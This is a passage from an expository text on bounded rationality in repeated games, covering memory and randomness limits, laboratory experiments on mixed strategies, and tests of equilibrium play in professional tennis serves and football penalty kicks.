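Ehud Lehrer proved a similar theorem in 1988 for players who remember only the last few rounds. Such a player can still follow a long sequence if no short stretch of it occurs twice. In the repeating cycle

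tails, tails, tails, heads, tails, heads, heads, heads

every run of three choices occurs only once, so a player who remembers the last three always knows what comes next. A player who remembers 20 rounds can follow a cycle of about a million. An opponent who does not know which cycle the player has picked must remember far more of the match to predict it. As Neyman explains, the opponent gains nothing in the limit unless their recall grows exponentially with the player's.

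These theorems describe the best use of a limited memory. They give no reason to think that people with limited memories are safe from exploitation, because people do not memorise long random sequences before they play. People tend to base their choices on the last round or two, a habit that even Shannon's small machine could exploit.

A player with a coin needs no memory in matching pennies. Randomness can thus substitute for memory, and the philosopher Thomas Icard builds on this in his argument about when it is rational to act randomly. But the substitution can fail in games where one round affects later ones. In the Big Match, Player 1 tries to predict whether Player 2 will choose 0 or 1, and scores a point for each correct prediction. If Player 1 ever predicts 1, that round's score repeats for ever. Player 1 can guarantee an average of nearly half a point per round with a memory that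 grows during the match. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) proves that a finite memory guarantees almost nothing if the opponent can see its contents, even when Player 1 can randomise freely.

### When forgetting helps both players

Limited memory can benefit both players in the prisoner's dilemma, unlike in a constant-sum game, where whatever one player loses through a poor memory the other gains. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) uses a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5. When both players know the number of rounds and have unlimited memory, the only equilibrium outcome is that both defect in every round.

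Now suppose both players use tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last action. In a match of 100 rounds, either could gain 2 points by defecting in the last round only, but an automaton needs 100 states to count to that round. A player with 99 states could defect in the last two rounds, but would earn 5 − 3 = 2 points in them, compared with 6 for cooperating. According to the University of Illinois' *Rationality and Complexity*, tit for tat is always an equilibrium if the players must use at least two states but fewer states than there are rounds.

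Cooperation can survive even when players have enough states to count the rounds. Neyman showed in 1985 that if the number of states is any fixed power of the number of rounds, a long enough match has equilibria close to full cooperation. In one such equilibrium, the players first exchange random sequences, called business cards, which they must later repeat back. Storing the cards uses up the states a player could otherwise use to count, and if one player gets a card wrong, the other defects for the rest of the match. This stops working if the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds at a fast enough rate, because the limit on states then no longer restricts the players.

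Halpern and Pass doubt that such elaborate strategies explain why people cooperate. They get the same result more simply by deducting points for memory use and giving later payoffs less weight. If each round counts 5 per cent less than the one before, a gain of 2 points after 100 rounds is worth only about 0.01 points at the start. A tiny deduction for the memory needed to count the rounds then outweighs the gain from defecting in the last one.

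### How many coin tosses a match requires

Budinich and Fortnow studied n rounds of matching pennies between players who have too few random bits, or coin tosses, for the whole match. In an approximate equilibrium, neither player can raise their average payoff by more than γ per round by changing strategy. If both players have the same number of random bits, such an equilibrium exists if and only if that number is at least (1 − γ)n. For example, with 90 bits each for 100 rounds, the smallest possible γ is 0.1.

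Ninety bits are enough. Both players toss coins for 90 rounds, then one always plays heads and the other alternates. They break even on average, and either could gain at most 10 stakes by predicting the last 10 rounds.

To show that fewer bits are not enough, Budinich and Fortnow describe an opponent who lists every plan that the player's coin tosses could produce. With 90 bits there are at most 2^90 plans. After each round, the opponent crosses out the plans that do not fit the player's choice, then predicts whatever most of the remaining plans would do next. If a fraction p of them agree, the opponent's average gain is 2p − 1. The opponent also learns something about which plan the player is using. In bits, the average amount is

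H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Share of remaining plans that agree | Opponent's average gain | Bits the opponent learns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.81 | 1.31 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.47 | 1.27 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The total is at least 1 in each round, so over 100 rounds the opponent's winnings and the bits learned must add up to at least 100 on average. There are only 90 bits to learn, so the opponent must win at least 10 stakes on average.

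Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2018), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extended this result from coin tosses to entropy, which also measures the randomness in uneven mixtures. They proved that an exact equilibrium of any repeated two-player zero-sum game needs at least as much entropy per round as the stage game's equilibrium does. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy and an even choice among three actions has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so an exact equilibrium of 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors needs about 158 bits.

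Other games can require far less randomness. Hubáček and colleagues add two actions to matching pennies, "cooperate" and "punish". If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points. A player who deviates gains 3 at once, but the opponent can then hold that player to −3 in every remaining round. As in the folk theorems, this threat lets both players cooperate in equilibrium until the last round, when they play matching pennies by tossing a coin. Each player therefore needs only one random bit, however long the match is.

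### Spending a limited supply of randomness

Someone who chooses heads 60 per cent of the time, independently in each round, uses about 97 per cent as much entropy as someone who tosses a fair coin, but loses an average of 20 stakes per 100 rounds to an opponent who always predicts heads. With the same entropy, the player could toss a fair coin in 97 rounds and be completely predictable in the other three, losing an average of 3 stakes.

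Neyman and Okada (2000), in *Repeated games with bounded entropy*, proved the general version of this result. Let U(h) be the most a player can guarantee in a single round with at most h bits of entropy. In a long match with an average of h bits per round, the player can guarantee approximately the value at h of the lowest concave curve on or above U. In matching pennies, that curve is a straight line from −1 at zero bits to 0 at one bit. The player reaches it by dividing the match into fully random rounds and fully predictable ones, which guarantees more than using the same amount of randomness to play every round with a slight bias.

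Neyman and Okada introduced strategic entropy, a measure of how uncertain a player's strategy leaves the opponent, in *Strategic entropy and complexity in repeated games* (1999). They used it to study limits on memory, because a player who can choose among only a limited number of automata has limited randomness. There are about 10^24 ways to build a ten-state automaton for matching pennies, so choosing one at random provides at most 80 bits, or a tenth of a bit per round in a match of 800 rounds. An opponent with unlimited memory and computing time could win at least 0.9 of a stake per round on average.

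### Hiding a pattern from an opponent with limited time

Listing all 2^90 plans would take the opponent an enormous amount of computing time. If opponents have less time, the player can use a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random input, or seed, into a long sequence. A generator is cryptographically secure if no polynomial-time test can reliably distinguish its output from coin tosses. A test runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length.

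Budinich and Fortnow proved that an opponent limited to polynomial time can gain only a negligible amount against a pseudorandom sequence. If such an opponent had a noticeable edge in some round, then running its strategy against a sequence and checking whether it won that round would be a test for randomness. The strategy would win half the time against real coin tosses and more often against the generator's output. This contradicts the assumption that no such test exists.

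Secure generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Modern cryptography assumes they exist. If they do, players limited to polynomial time can come very close to equilibrium in a long match with far fewer random bits than rounds, for example about the square root of the number of rounds. If they don't, Hubáček and colleagues showed that an efficient opponent can profit from a player who uses too few bits. The profit they could prove is small because it comes from correctly predicting a single round.

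The generator has to be a good one, as Dierks's program showed in the 1999 rock-paper-scissors contest.

Halpern and Pass apply the same reasoning to people, arguing that a sequence is random enough if it looks random to an opponent willing to do only a limited amount of work. The bot whose rule distinguished nine situations was effectively random to Brockbank and Vul's students, but a program that kept separate counts for each situation would soon have beaten it.

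### Charging for randomness

Players may also be able to randomise, but only with a penalty. In Halpern and Pass's version of rock-paper-scissors, players choose programs to play a single round. Each player receives a payoff of +1, 0 or −1, minus 1 if their program always plays the same action or minus 2 if it randomises.

This game has no equilibrium. A mixed strategy earns an average of what its actions earn, so some action in the mixture earns at least as much as the mixture itself and costs less. Neither player would therefore randomise in equilibrium. But if both play fixed actions, at least one of them can gain by switching.

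The argument holds however small the penalty for randomising is, but the consequences depend on its size. If randomising lowers a player's payoff by only 0.01 relative to a fixed action, neither player can gain more than 0.01 by abandoning an even mixture. Even mixing also remains the safest choice, because it guarantees an expected payoff of −0.01, whereas a fixed action can lose 1.

In a second version, randomizing does not lower a player's payoff, but computing beyond some limit does. This version has no exact equilibrium either. A program that uses only coin tosses cannot choose among three actions with exactly equal probability in a limited number of steps, because the number of possible results is a power of two, which is not divisible by three. But players can come so close to an equilibrium that the difference hardly matters. A program can toss two coins, assign three of the four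 results to rock, paper and scissors, and toss both again if the fourth comes up. After 20 tosses, the chance that it still has no answer is about one in a million.

Halpern and Pass suggest that such charges explain why people randomise badly. They acknowledge that their framework can make almost any strategy optimal if the charges are suitable, so the explanation needs independent evidence about the charges. The experiment in which a computer shuffled people's choices provides some of this evidence. The shuffling largely removed the effort of randomising, and departures from equilibrium were small but did not disappear, so that effort probably explains part of the problem.

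### Charging for actions

Ben-Sasson and colleagues assign a payoff deduction to each action or deterministic strategy, with no extra deduction for mixing. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, for example, playing paper might lower a player's payoff by 0.3. Under this setup, an equilibrium always exists.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium probability | 43.3% | 33.3% | 23.3% |
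| Average payoff before the charge | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Average payoff after the charge | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The charge leads players to play rock more and scissors less. This makes paper profitable enough to offset the charge, so they play it no less often than before.

The game is no longer constant-sum, because the charges leave the players with less in total. But Ben-Sasson and colleagues show that it has the same equilibria as a constant-sum game in which each player pays their charge to the opponent. Players cannot affect the charges they receive, so their best responses are the same in both games. Fictitious play and low-regret learning therefore still lead towards equilibrium.

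Costs can also make it rational to choose a program that usually loses. In another of their examples, two chess players compete for $100,000 and can each buy a basic program for $10,000 or an advanced one for $50,000. The advanced program raises White's chance of winning by 38 percentage points, worth $38,000, but costs $40,000 more. It raises Black's chance by 42 points, worth $42,000, so only Black should buy it. White then loses 87 per cent of the time, but buying the advanced program would leave White $2,000 worse off on average.

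When effort is counted, a habit can also do better than equilibrium play. A player with the slight preference for rock described earlier loses at most about 0.03 of a stake per round. If eliminating that bias would take effort worth more than this, the player does better to keep it, even against an opponent who exploits it perfectly.

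## Intuition, deliberation and expertise

Playing by habit or hunch saves effort, but the case for it would be stronger if it also earned more than careful thought, even ignoring the effort saved. Duffy, Naddeo and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Cognitive load and mixed strategies* by occupying part of people's attention while they played.

### Playing with six digits in mind

The 130 students in the experiment each played 100 rounds of hide-and-seek, a game related to Pursue-Evade, against computer programs. A student earned 1 point for choosing Up when the program chose Down, 2 points for choosing Down when it chose Up, and nothing if the choices matched. A student who plays the equilibrium strategy chooses Up two-thirds of the time and averages 0.667 points per round against any opponent.

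Before each round, the student memorised a new number, then typed it in after seeing the result. The numbers had six digits in one block of 50 rounds and one digit in the other. The experimenters paid $1.50 per point for 30 randomly chosen rounds, minus one round for each number the student got wrong. Students recalled 88 per cent of the six-digit numbers and 98 per cent of the one-digit numbers.

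Each student faced a naive program in one block and an exploitative program in the other. One naive program mixed evenly, so a student who always played Down would average 1 point. The other repeated Up, Down, Down, and a student who noticed could average 1.33 points by repeating Down, Up, Up. After five rounds of equilibrium play, the exploitative programs played the equilibrium half the time and tried to exploit the student the rest of the time. One responded to the proportions of Up and Down in the student's last four choices, and the other checked whether recent choices fitted win-stay, lose-shift or its opposite.

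| Program | Points per round with six digits | Points per round with one digit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixes evenly | 0.779 | 0.794 | −0.015 |
| Repeats Up, Down, Down | 0.855 | 0.753 | +0.102 |
| Exploits proportions | 0.664 | 0.601 | +0.063 |
| Exploits win-stay, lose-shift | 0.707 | 0.735 | −0.028 |
| Average of the four programs | 0.751 | 0.721 | +0.030 |
| Average of all rounds | 0.737 | 0.730 | +0.007 |

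The difference over all rounds could easily be due to chance. But students happened to face the exploitative programs more often when they had to remember six digits (76 blocks against 54). After adjusting for this, Duffy and colleagues found that the heavier load raised earnings by 0.03 points per round (standard error 0.014), or about 4 per cent.

This is weak evidence that thinking less helps. The largest gain came against the program that repeated a pattern, although a full memory should make patterns harder to notice. The difference was also reversed against two of the four programs. The standard error is about what it would be if all 13,000 rounds were independent, but a student who finds the pattern earns more in every later round against that program. A few extra discoveries in one group could therefore produce much of the difference.

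The results on learning are a little firmer. With one digit to remember, students earned 0.054 points more per round in the second half of a block than in the first. With six digits, they earned 0.018 points less, a change that was not significant. Students therefore earned about 0.066 points more per round with six digits than with one in the first 25 rounds, but no more in the last 25.

Duffy and colleagues call this over-experimentation. They suggest that students with spare attention try different approaches early on, which lowers their earnings, and that what they learn does not make up for the loss within 50 rounds. The students' early choices were also slightly slower under the lighter load, which is consistent with this explanation. But the explanation rests on earnings and response times, because the researchers did not measure experimentation directly. They leave open whether the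 lighter load would lead to higher total earnings in a longer match. In the second half of a block, students earned only 0.006 points more per round under the lighter load, too little to distinguish from zero. At that rate, they would need about 275 more rounds to recover what they had lost in the first 25.

Neither group deliberated for long. Students made 95 per cent of their choices within three seconds, whatever they had to remember, and they could think freely between typing in one number and seeing the next. The experiment therefore compares fast choices made under slightly different levels of distraction.

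When students had only one digit to remember, each additional grade point (on a scale from 0 to 4) was associated with about 0.09 more points per round, but grades made no difference when they had six digits to remember. On these estimates, a student would need a grade average of nearly 3.9 to earn more under the lighter load than under the heavier one.

Geng, Peng, Shachat and Zhong (2015), whose experiment Duffy and colleagues describe, found no such link among adolescents who took reasoning and mathematics tests and played against each other. Those with higher scores did not earn more or play closer to equilibrium. The opponents may explain the different results, since a clever player can find more to exploit in a computer that repeats a pattern than in another adolescent.

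Memory load did not explain departures from equilibrium either. Against the exploitative programs, students chose Down 54 per cent of the time under the heavier load and 56 per cent under the lighter one, compared with 33 per cent in equilibrium. Both groups also showed serial dependence, and there was only weak evidence that load affected it.

### Whether the guesser has an edge

Poe's clever schoolboy was the guesser, and Eliaz and Rubinstein tested whether that role is an advantage in itself. They paired students at New York University for 24 rounds of computerized matching pennies and paid 50 cents per win. In the main version, a "misleader" chose 0 or 1, and a "guesser" then tried to name the number without seeing it. Other versions reversed the order of moves or called the players "odd" and "even".

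| Version | Pairs | Rounds won by the player trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| Guesser chooses second | 55 | 52.6% |
| Guesser chooses first | 29 | 48.6% |
| Even player chooses second | 29 | 54.2% |
| Even player chooses first | 26 | 52.1% |

In the main version, guessers finished ahead in 28 matches and behind in 16, with 11 draws. Their lead was as large in the last 12 rounds as in the first 12, so practice did not remove it. Guessers earned about 30 cents more per match than they would have averaged by tossing a coin.

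Eliaz and Rubinstein conclude that trying to match is an advantage whichever player moves first, though guessers who chose first lost more rounds than they won. Across the four versions, the matching player won 52 per cent of 3,336 rounds. A gap that large in either direction would occur by chance only about one time in forty, so there is probably an edge, but a small one. In a fifth version, players built two-letter words and neither had to match the other. The second player won 51.1 per cent of rounds, a result that chance could easily produce.

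The guessers' edge may come from the labels, since "guesser" encourages a player to look for patterns, while "misleader" encourages a player to concentrate on seeming random, which people do badly. Another possible reason is that a Mismatcher must predict the opponent's choice and then reverse it, which adds a step to get wrong. Simulated players with either handicap lost by about the same margin as the misleaders.

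The students' habits also explain part of the guessers' advantage. A guesser wins when both players choose the same number. After such a win, guessers repeated their choice 61 per cent of the time and misleaders 58 per cent, so if they chose independently, they would match again about 52 per cent of the time. After a misleader's win, these habits favoured neither player. Overall, these habits would give guessers about 51 per cent of rounds. The same explanation fails in the odd-and-even version, where the players' habits should have favoured the odd player, who lost.

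A runs test identified 24 per cent of the guessers as non-random, compared with 13 per cent of misleaders, so the guessers did not win by being more random. They also showed no signs of reasoning like Poe's boy after losing a round. In one of Eliaz and Rubinstein's simulations, a misleader did better by sometimes failing to play the best response, because the mistakes disrupted the timing of the players' responses to each other.

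### Imitation and chimpanzees

Some fast responses are hard to suppress even when they lose money. In an experiment by Richard Cook and colleagues (2012), pairs played rock-paper-scissors while one or both players wore blindfolds. They tied about as often as expected by chance when neither could see, but more often when one could, which suggests that the sighted players were copying gestures involuntarily. The stakes were tiny, so Michèle Belot, Vincent Crawford and Cecilia Heyes (2013) repeated the test with matching pennies and larger payments. People still copied their opponents, even when copying made them lose.

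When players are face to face, this reflex helps a Matcher and hurts a Mismatcher. But it cannot explain the guessers' edge in New York, because those players saw only each other's past choices on a screen.

Animals can choose actions in close to equilibrium proportions without being taught game theory. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, Martin, Bhui and colleagues (2014) had chimpanzees play three competitive games. The chimpanzees chose each action at very nearly the equilibrium rate, and when the payoffs changed, their choices shifted as the theory predicted. They came closer to equilibrium than two groups of people who also did not know their opponents' payoffs and could not talk to each other.

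But the chimpanzees also responded more to past rounds than the people did, so they weren't necessarily harder to predict, even though they matched the equilibrium proportions better. Martin and colleagues compared results from separate experiments, so we can't tell from them whether a chimpanzee would beat a person.

### When a hunch about an opponent deserves trust

In Kahneman and Klein's account, skilled intuition needs long practice with prompt and clear feedback, as well as regularities to learn. Players in repeated games get prompt feedback, since they see the result of every round, but it isn't clear. Someone whose hunches are right 52.6 per cent of the time, like the guessers in New York, would have to play about 1,500 rounds before their record stood two standard errors above chance, and until then they could hardly tell whether their hunches were good or just lucky.

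People who try to play randomly and fail leave patterns that an opponent can learn, but they may change their play once those patterns make them lose. Skilled intuition is more plausible where many opponents share a habit, because a player can then practise on hundreds of people, and what the player learns stays useful if one of them changes. The Facebook players who won slightly more than they lost had this kind of practice. Kahneman and Klein count poker among the environments regular enough for skill despite a large element of chance.

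People also judge how regular an opponent will be before they have much evidence, and they can be wrong. In *Mind-Reading and Behavior-Reading against Agents with and without Anthropomorphic Features* (Terada and Yamada, 2017), 85 students played 15 six-round games of matching pennies, with the last round worth twenty times as much as the others. The opponent appeared as a laptop, one of two robots or a man, but followed the same rules in every case. In the first three games, it kept to a simple pattern, such as heads every time. In the other twelve, it kept to a pattern for five rounds and broke it in the sixth.

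A student who realised that the sixth round would always break the pattern could win 20 points in that round, while a coin toss would average zero. Students exploited the opponents that looked like machines, but mixed their choices against the man. Terada and Yamada attribute this to a belief that people, unlike machines, can change their behaviour at any time. That caution would make sense against a real person trying to win, but against this opponent it gave up points that were easy to win.

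### Footballers and poker players in the laboratory

Professional footballers who take or face penalties have good reason to learn to be unpredictable. In *Experientia Docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) brought players from Spanish teams into a university laboratory to test whether they could be unpredictable in card games. The first game had the same structure as a penalty kick, with payoffs based on how often real kicks succeed. In equilibrium, one player chooses a given card about 36 per cent of the time and the other about 55 per cent. The second was O'Neill's game, which none of the footballers had seen before.

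In both games the professionals played very close to equilibrium, and their choices showed no serial dependence. In O'Neill's game, where the equilibrium proportions are 40, 20, 20 and 20 per cent, they averaged 39.8, 20.0, 19.8 and 20.4. College students played far from equilibrium in both games.

Those figures may make the professionals' play look closer to equilibrium than it was. Wooders (2010), in *Does Experience Teach?*, reanalysed the data and found that professionals who played an action too often in the first half of the experiment tended to play it too rarely in the second. They seem to have been balancing their totals. Suppose a player shows the joker 45 per cent of the time in the first half of O'Neill's game and 35 per cent in the second. The overall rate is the equilibrium 40 per cent, but an opponent in the first player's role who kept count could win 45 per cent of rounds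 in the first half and 43 per cent in the second, instead of the equilibrium 40.

Wooders also found that the professionals' individual proportions varied less than independent random choices would. A player who chose a card with a probability of 36 per cent in each of 200 rounds would miss that proportion by more than five percentage points about one time in eight. *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* (Levitt, List and Reiley, 2009) reports that none of the professionals missed by that much in the penalty game. The students were closer to equilibrium play than the professionals were on every point Wooders examined.

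Levitt and colleagues tried to reproduce the original result with other players: 46 students, a group of bridge professionals, 130 poker players at the 2006 World Series of Poker and 32 people from three American soccer teams, nearly all professionals. Most of the poker players were serious, playing 25 hours a week and earning about $120,000 a year from the game on average. Participants played in pairs, with 75 rounds in each role. The soccer players played only O'Neill's game, while the other groups played either that or a version of hide-and-seek.

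None of the groups came close to the Spanish results. In hide-and-seek, the equilibrium is to play a red card 67 per cent of the time. Students did so 61 per cent of the time and poker players 56 per cent. As pursuers, three-quarters of the poker players missed the equilibrium proportion by more than ten percentage points, compared with about 7 per cent of equilibrium players who would do so by chance. In O'Neill's game, 63 per cent of the American footballers missed at least one equilibrium proportion by that much in one role and 25 per cent did in the other, compared with about 15 per cent expected by chance.

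A defender of the Spanish result can point to differences between the experiments, several of which Levitt and colleagues list. The Americans played in their locker rooms against teammates, without screens to hide the backs of their cards. They played fewer rounds in each role and knew in advance how many rounds there would be. Most American pairs had no goalkeeper, whereas every Spanish pair had one. Nobody knows which of these differences mattered, if any did.

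The American players may also have had little relevant skill. Few professional footballers take penalties in matches, and 44 per cent of those asked about their approach said they always did the same thing, such as kicking to the left. When Levitt and colleagues asked twelve of the players whether the card game reminded them of any other game, none mentioned penalties. They asked the other twenty about penalties directly, and only five gave a clear yes.

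Even if the Spanish professionals did transfer their skill, the experiment would not show that it earned them more, because they played one another and one player's gain was another's loss.

The 34 poker players who faced a computer provide a better test of earnings. For 21 of them, the computer began with equilibrium play and then increasingly tried to predict and exploit their choices. Levitt and colleagues warned them of this, so they had no reason to depart from equilibrium on the assumption that the computer was playing badly. They departed from it anyway but lost little by doing so, winning 49.6 per cent of the payoffs in hide-and-seek and 48.5 per cent in O'Neill's game, compared with the 50 per cent that equilibrium play would have averaged over the two roles.

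The other 13 faced a computer that chose every card equally often. In O'Neill's game they won 57.5 per cent of the payoffs, and 12 of the 13 finished ahead. The best response would have won 62.5 per cent, so they achieved more than half of the possible gain over equilibrium play. In hide-and-seek the same players won only 50.9 per cent, although they could have gained much more from the computer's bias there too.

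## Evidence from professional sport

Professional athletes spend years practising their games and compete for far more money than experimenters can offer, so they are good candidates for equilibrium play. But nobody knows the exact payoffs of a tennis serve or a penalty kick, so researchers have to test for equilibrium play indirectly instead of calculating the equilibrium proportions and checking whether players match them.

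### Testing for equilibrium without knowing the payoffs

*Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) treats each tennis point as a small constant-sum game. The server aims to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver leans left or right in anticipation. Each cell of the table gives the server's chance of winning the point in the paper's invented but realistic example.

| Server ↓ / Receiver → | Leans left | Leans right |
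|---|---|---|
| Serves left | 58% | 79% |
| Serves right | 73% | 49% |

In equilibrium the receiver leans left two-thirds of the time, and the server then wins 65 per cent of points with either serve. Nobody can observe which way the receiver leans in anticipation in a real match, but we can count how often the server wins after serving to each side. If the receiver is playing the equilibrium, the two win rates should be equal apart from luck.

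The server's win rates therefore test the receiver's play. If the receiver leans left only 60 per cent of the time, the server wins 66.4 per cent of points by serving left and 63.4 per cent by serving right. A server who keeps using both serves is then also making a mistake, because always serving left would win more points against this receiver.

The other test is whether the server's choices are serially independent. Walker, Wooders and Rabah Amir later proved that equilibrium play in tennis means playing each point as if it were the only one. Their proof assumes that the players' chances of winning a point do not depend on earlier choices or on the score.

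### From 3,000 serves to half a million

Walker and Wooders watched recordings of ten major men's tennis matches with about 3,000 first serves. They grouped the serves by server and side of the court, which gave them 40 groups. The difference in win rates between serves to the left and serves to the right was statistically significant in only one group, when chance would produce about two. However, the servers switched direction more often than random play would.

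With about 75 serves per set, however, the two win rates had to differ by roughly 22 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. *Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) points out that they differed by at least five points in 29 of the 40 sets. Luck alone would produce differences that large in at least 26 sets, so this is not evidence against equilibrium either. The sample was too small to settle the question.

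In *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) repeated the test with 465,262 serves from 3,172 matches, recorded by the Hawk-Eye ball-tracking system. For men's first serves, 5.06 per cent of the sets had significantly unequal win rates, almost exactly the 5 per cent expected by chance. Men won 65.0 per cent of points after serving left and 64.7 per cent after serving right from one side of the court, and 63.9 and 63.8 per cent from the other.

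Women's results were further from equilibrium. The test did not reject equal win rates when the receiver was in the better-ranked half of the sample, but it did when she was in the lower-ranked half. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that bad positioning hurts a receiver more against men's faster serves, so men with this weakness seldom reach the top tournaments.

The men's result is strong evidence that receivers do not all lean too far in the same direction. It is weaker evidence about individual receivers, because each set still contained only about 31 first serves. With so few serves, luck alone gives the difference between the two win rates a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. If the true differences also varied from set to set, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the observed standard deviation would rise only to about 18, an increase the test would probably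 not detect. Yet a server who found the better side could win about two more points in every hundred, enough to raise a typical man's chance of winning a game on his serve from about 81 to 85 per cent.

Gauriot and colleagues clearly rejected serial independence in serve direction for both sexes. The average correlation between the directions of successive first serves was −0.086 for men and −0.150 for women. At these correlations, a man who serves equally often to both sides repeats his last direction about 46 per cent of the time, and a woman about 43 per cent. The figure would be about 48 per cent in random sequences of this length with equal numbers of serves to each side. Better-ranked men came closer to independence, but rank made no detectable difference among women.

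Opponents can gain little from this habit. In Walker and Wooders's example, a receiver who knew that the chance of a left serve had moved four percentage points from its equilibrium level, and responded perfectly, would win about one more point in every hundred. The habit may not be a mistake either. If repeating a serve makes it more accurate or easier to return, the players' chances of winning a point depend on earlier serves, and so do the equilibrium proportions of left and right serves.

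Some servers may follow simple rules. *Equilibrium or Simple Rule at Wimbledon?* (Tang, Hsu and Huang, 2004) studied men's, women's and junior matches that passed all of Walker and Wooders's tests. For a significant number of top players, simple rules that use little information still "outperform the minimax hypothesis", and juniors tended to use simpler rules than adults. But "outperform" seems to mean that the rules describe players' serves better, which doesn't imply that players who follow them win more points.

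### Penalty kicks

A penalty kick in football is closer to a single round of matching pennies, because the goalkeeper must move before seeing clearly where the ball is going. Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose (2002) studied all 459 penalties in the top French and Italian leagues over three years. According to Gauriot and colleagues, the results fitted the theory's broad predictions, for example that kickers choose the centre more often than goalkeepers do. Among the 27 kickers with at least five kicks, five had scoring rates that differed across directions at the 10 per cent significance level, compared with 2.7 expected by chance.

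Ignacio Palacios-Huerta (2003) used 1,417 penalty kicks over five years and focused on the 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who were each involved in at least 30. Only two of the kickers scored significantly more often on one side than the other, about what chance would produce. But this test could have missed large differences. If a kicker scores on 80% of his kicks overall and takes 15 to each side, his scoring rates on the two sides must differ by about 29 percentage points for the difference to be significant.

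Combining kicks against different goalkeepers can also make equilibrium play look like a mistake. Suppose a kicker faces two goalkeepers equally often. Against the first, he kicks left 70 per cent of the time and scores 85 per cent of his kicks to either side. Against the second, he kicks left 30 per cent of the time and scores 75 per cent of his kicks to either side. In the combined record, he scores 82 per cent of his left kicks and 78 per cent of his right kicks, although he could not have gained by changing sides against either goalkeeper.

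The penalty results are consistent with equilibrium, but also with errors that an opponent could profitably exploit. Studying the same two tennis players for a whole match avoids this problem.

### Calculating the best serve

By contrast, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, estimated that top male players could win many more of their service games just by choosing better where to serve. Their model includes a third direction, straight at the receiver's body, and covers a whole service game, in which one player serves until someone has won at least four points and leads by two.

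Anderson and colleagues first list the 298 situations a server can be in. Each combines the score, whether it is a first or second serve, and the directions of the last two first serves. They include those directions to allow for "muscle memory", meaning that a recent serve may affect how well the server hits the next one or how well the receiver returns it.

Anderson and colleagues next estimated, for each serve direction in each situation, the chance that the serve lands in and the chance that the server wins the rally if it does. The data came from the Match Charting Project, in which volunteers record matches shot by shot. Most pairs of players had only 100 to 200 usable service games, far too few to estimate every probability separately. The researchers therefore assumed that many situations have the same probabilities, which left 32 numbers to estimate for each pair.

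The last step is dynamic programming, which finds the best choice in each situation by working backwards from the end of the game. The value of a first serve in a given direction is

(chance it lands in) × [(chance of winning the rally) × W₁ + (chance of losing the rally) × W₀] + (chance of a fault) × W₂,

where W₁, W₀ and W₂ are the server's chances of winning the game after winning the point, after losing it, and when about to hit a second serve. If the score is 40–30, winning the point wins the game, so W₁ is 1. Suppose W₀ is 0.69 and W₂ is 0.85. A serve that lands in 60 per cent of the time and then wins 75 per cent of rallies is worth about 0.89. One that lands in 70 per cent of the time but wins only 68 per cent of rallies is worth slightly less. The server should choose the first.

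A tennis game can return to 40–40 repeatedly, so Anderson and colleagues solved together for the chances of winning from each of the late scores, then worked backwards to the start of the game. They compared the resulting strategy with the mix of serves each player used.

| Server and receiver | Serves used | Estimated chance of winning the service game | With the calculated strategy | Gain in percentage points |
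|---|---|---|---|---|
| Djokovic to Federer | 2,372 | 78.1% | 86.9% | 8.8 |
| Federer to Djokovic | 2,333 | 81.8% | 87.7% | 5.9 |
| Federer to Nadal | 2,011 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 6.5 |
| Nadal to Federer | 1,882 | 80.7% | 88.4% | 7.7 |
| Nadal to Djokovic | 1,405 | 71.2% | 91.6% | 20.4 |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 1,344 | 84.8% | 93.7% | 8.9 |
| Murray to Djokovic | 1,328 | 71.7% | 86.9% | 15.2 |
| Djokovic to Murray | 1,201 | 79.2% | 90.5% | 11.3 |
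| Sampras to Agassi | 1,181 | 86.6% | 94.9% | 8.3 |
| Agassi to Sampras | 1,050 | 85.9% | 93.6% | 7.7 |

Tennis scoring magnifies small advantages. A server who goes from winning 50 per cent of points to 55 per cent goes from winning 50 per cent of his service games to 62 per cent. Even so, Nadal's improvement is large. If his chance of winning were the same on every point, he would have to win about 71 per cent of points on his serve, instead of 59 per cent, to achieve it.

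Planning ahead contributes almost nothing to these gains. A strategy that only tries to win the current point, allowing for a possible second serve, does just as well for Nadal and at most about one percentage point worse for the others. In this model, the players fall short because they lack accurate knowledge of which serves work best against a particular opponent.

### Whether the gains would last

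The calculation assumes that the receiver keeps playing as before. But the calculated strategy always picks the same direction in the same situation, so a receiver could learn it. For example, Djokovic would generally hit his first serves to Nadal's backhand under this strategy. In Walker and Wooders's example, a server who always serves left against a receiver leaning left 60 per cent of the time gains 1.4 percentage points over the equilibrium payoff. Once the receiver leans left every time, the server's payoff falls to 7 percentage points below equilibrium.

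For this reason, Anderson and colleagues do not advise players to use the calculated strategies. They built a more robust mixed strategy by drawing many plausible sets of probabilities, finding the best serves for each set, and averaging the results. For Federer serving to Djokovic, this strategy beat his actual mix but gained less than the unmixed strategy. Mixing makes the change in serving harder for a receiver to notice, but the estimated gain still assumes that the receiver doesn't respond.

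Estimation error is a more basic problem, because the direction that looks best in the data is often one where the server was lucky. Suppose the server's true win rate is 60 per cent in all three directions, and each rate is estimated from 100 serves. The highest of the three estimates will average about 64 per cent. Serving in that direction every time would seem to raise the chance of winning a service game from 74 to 81 per cent, but the true gain would be zero.

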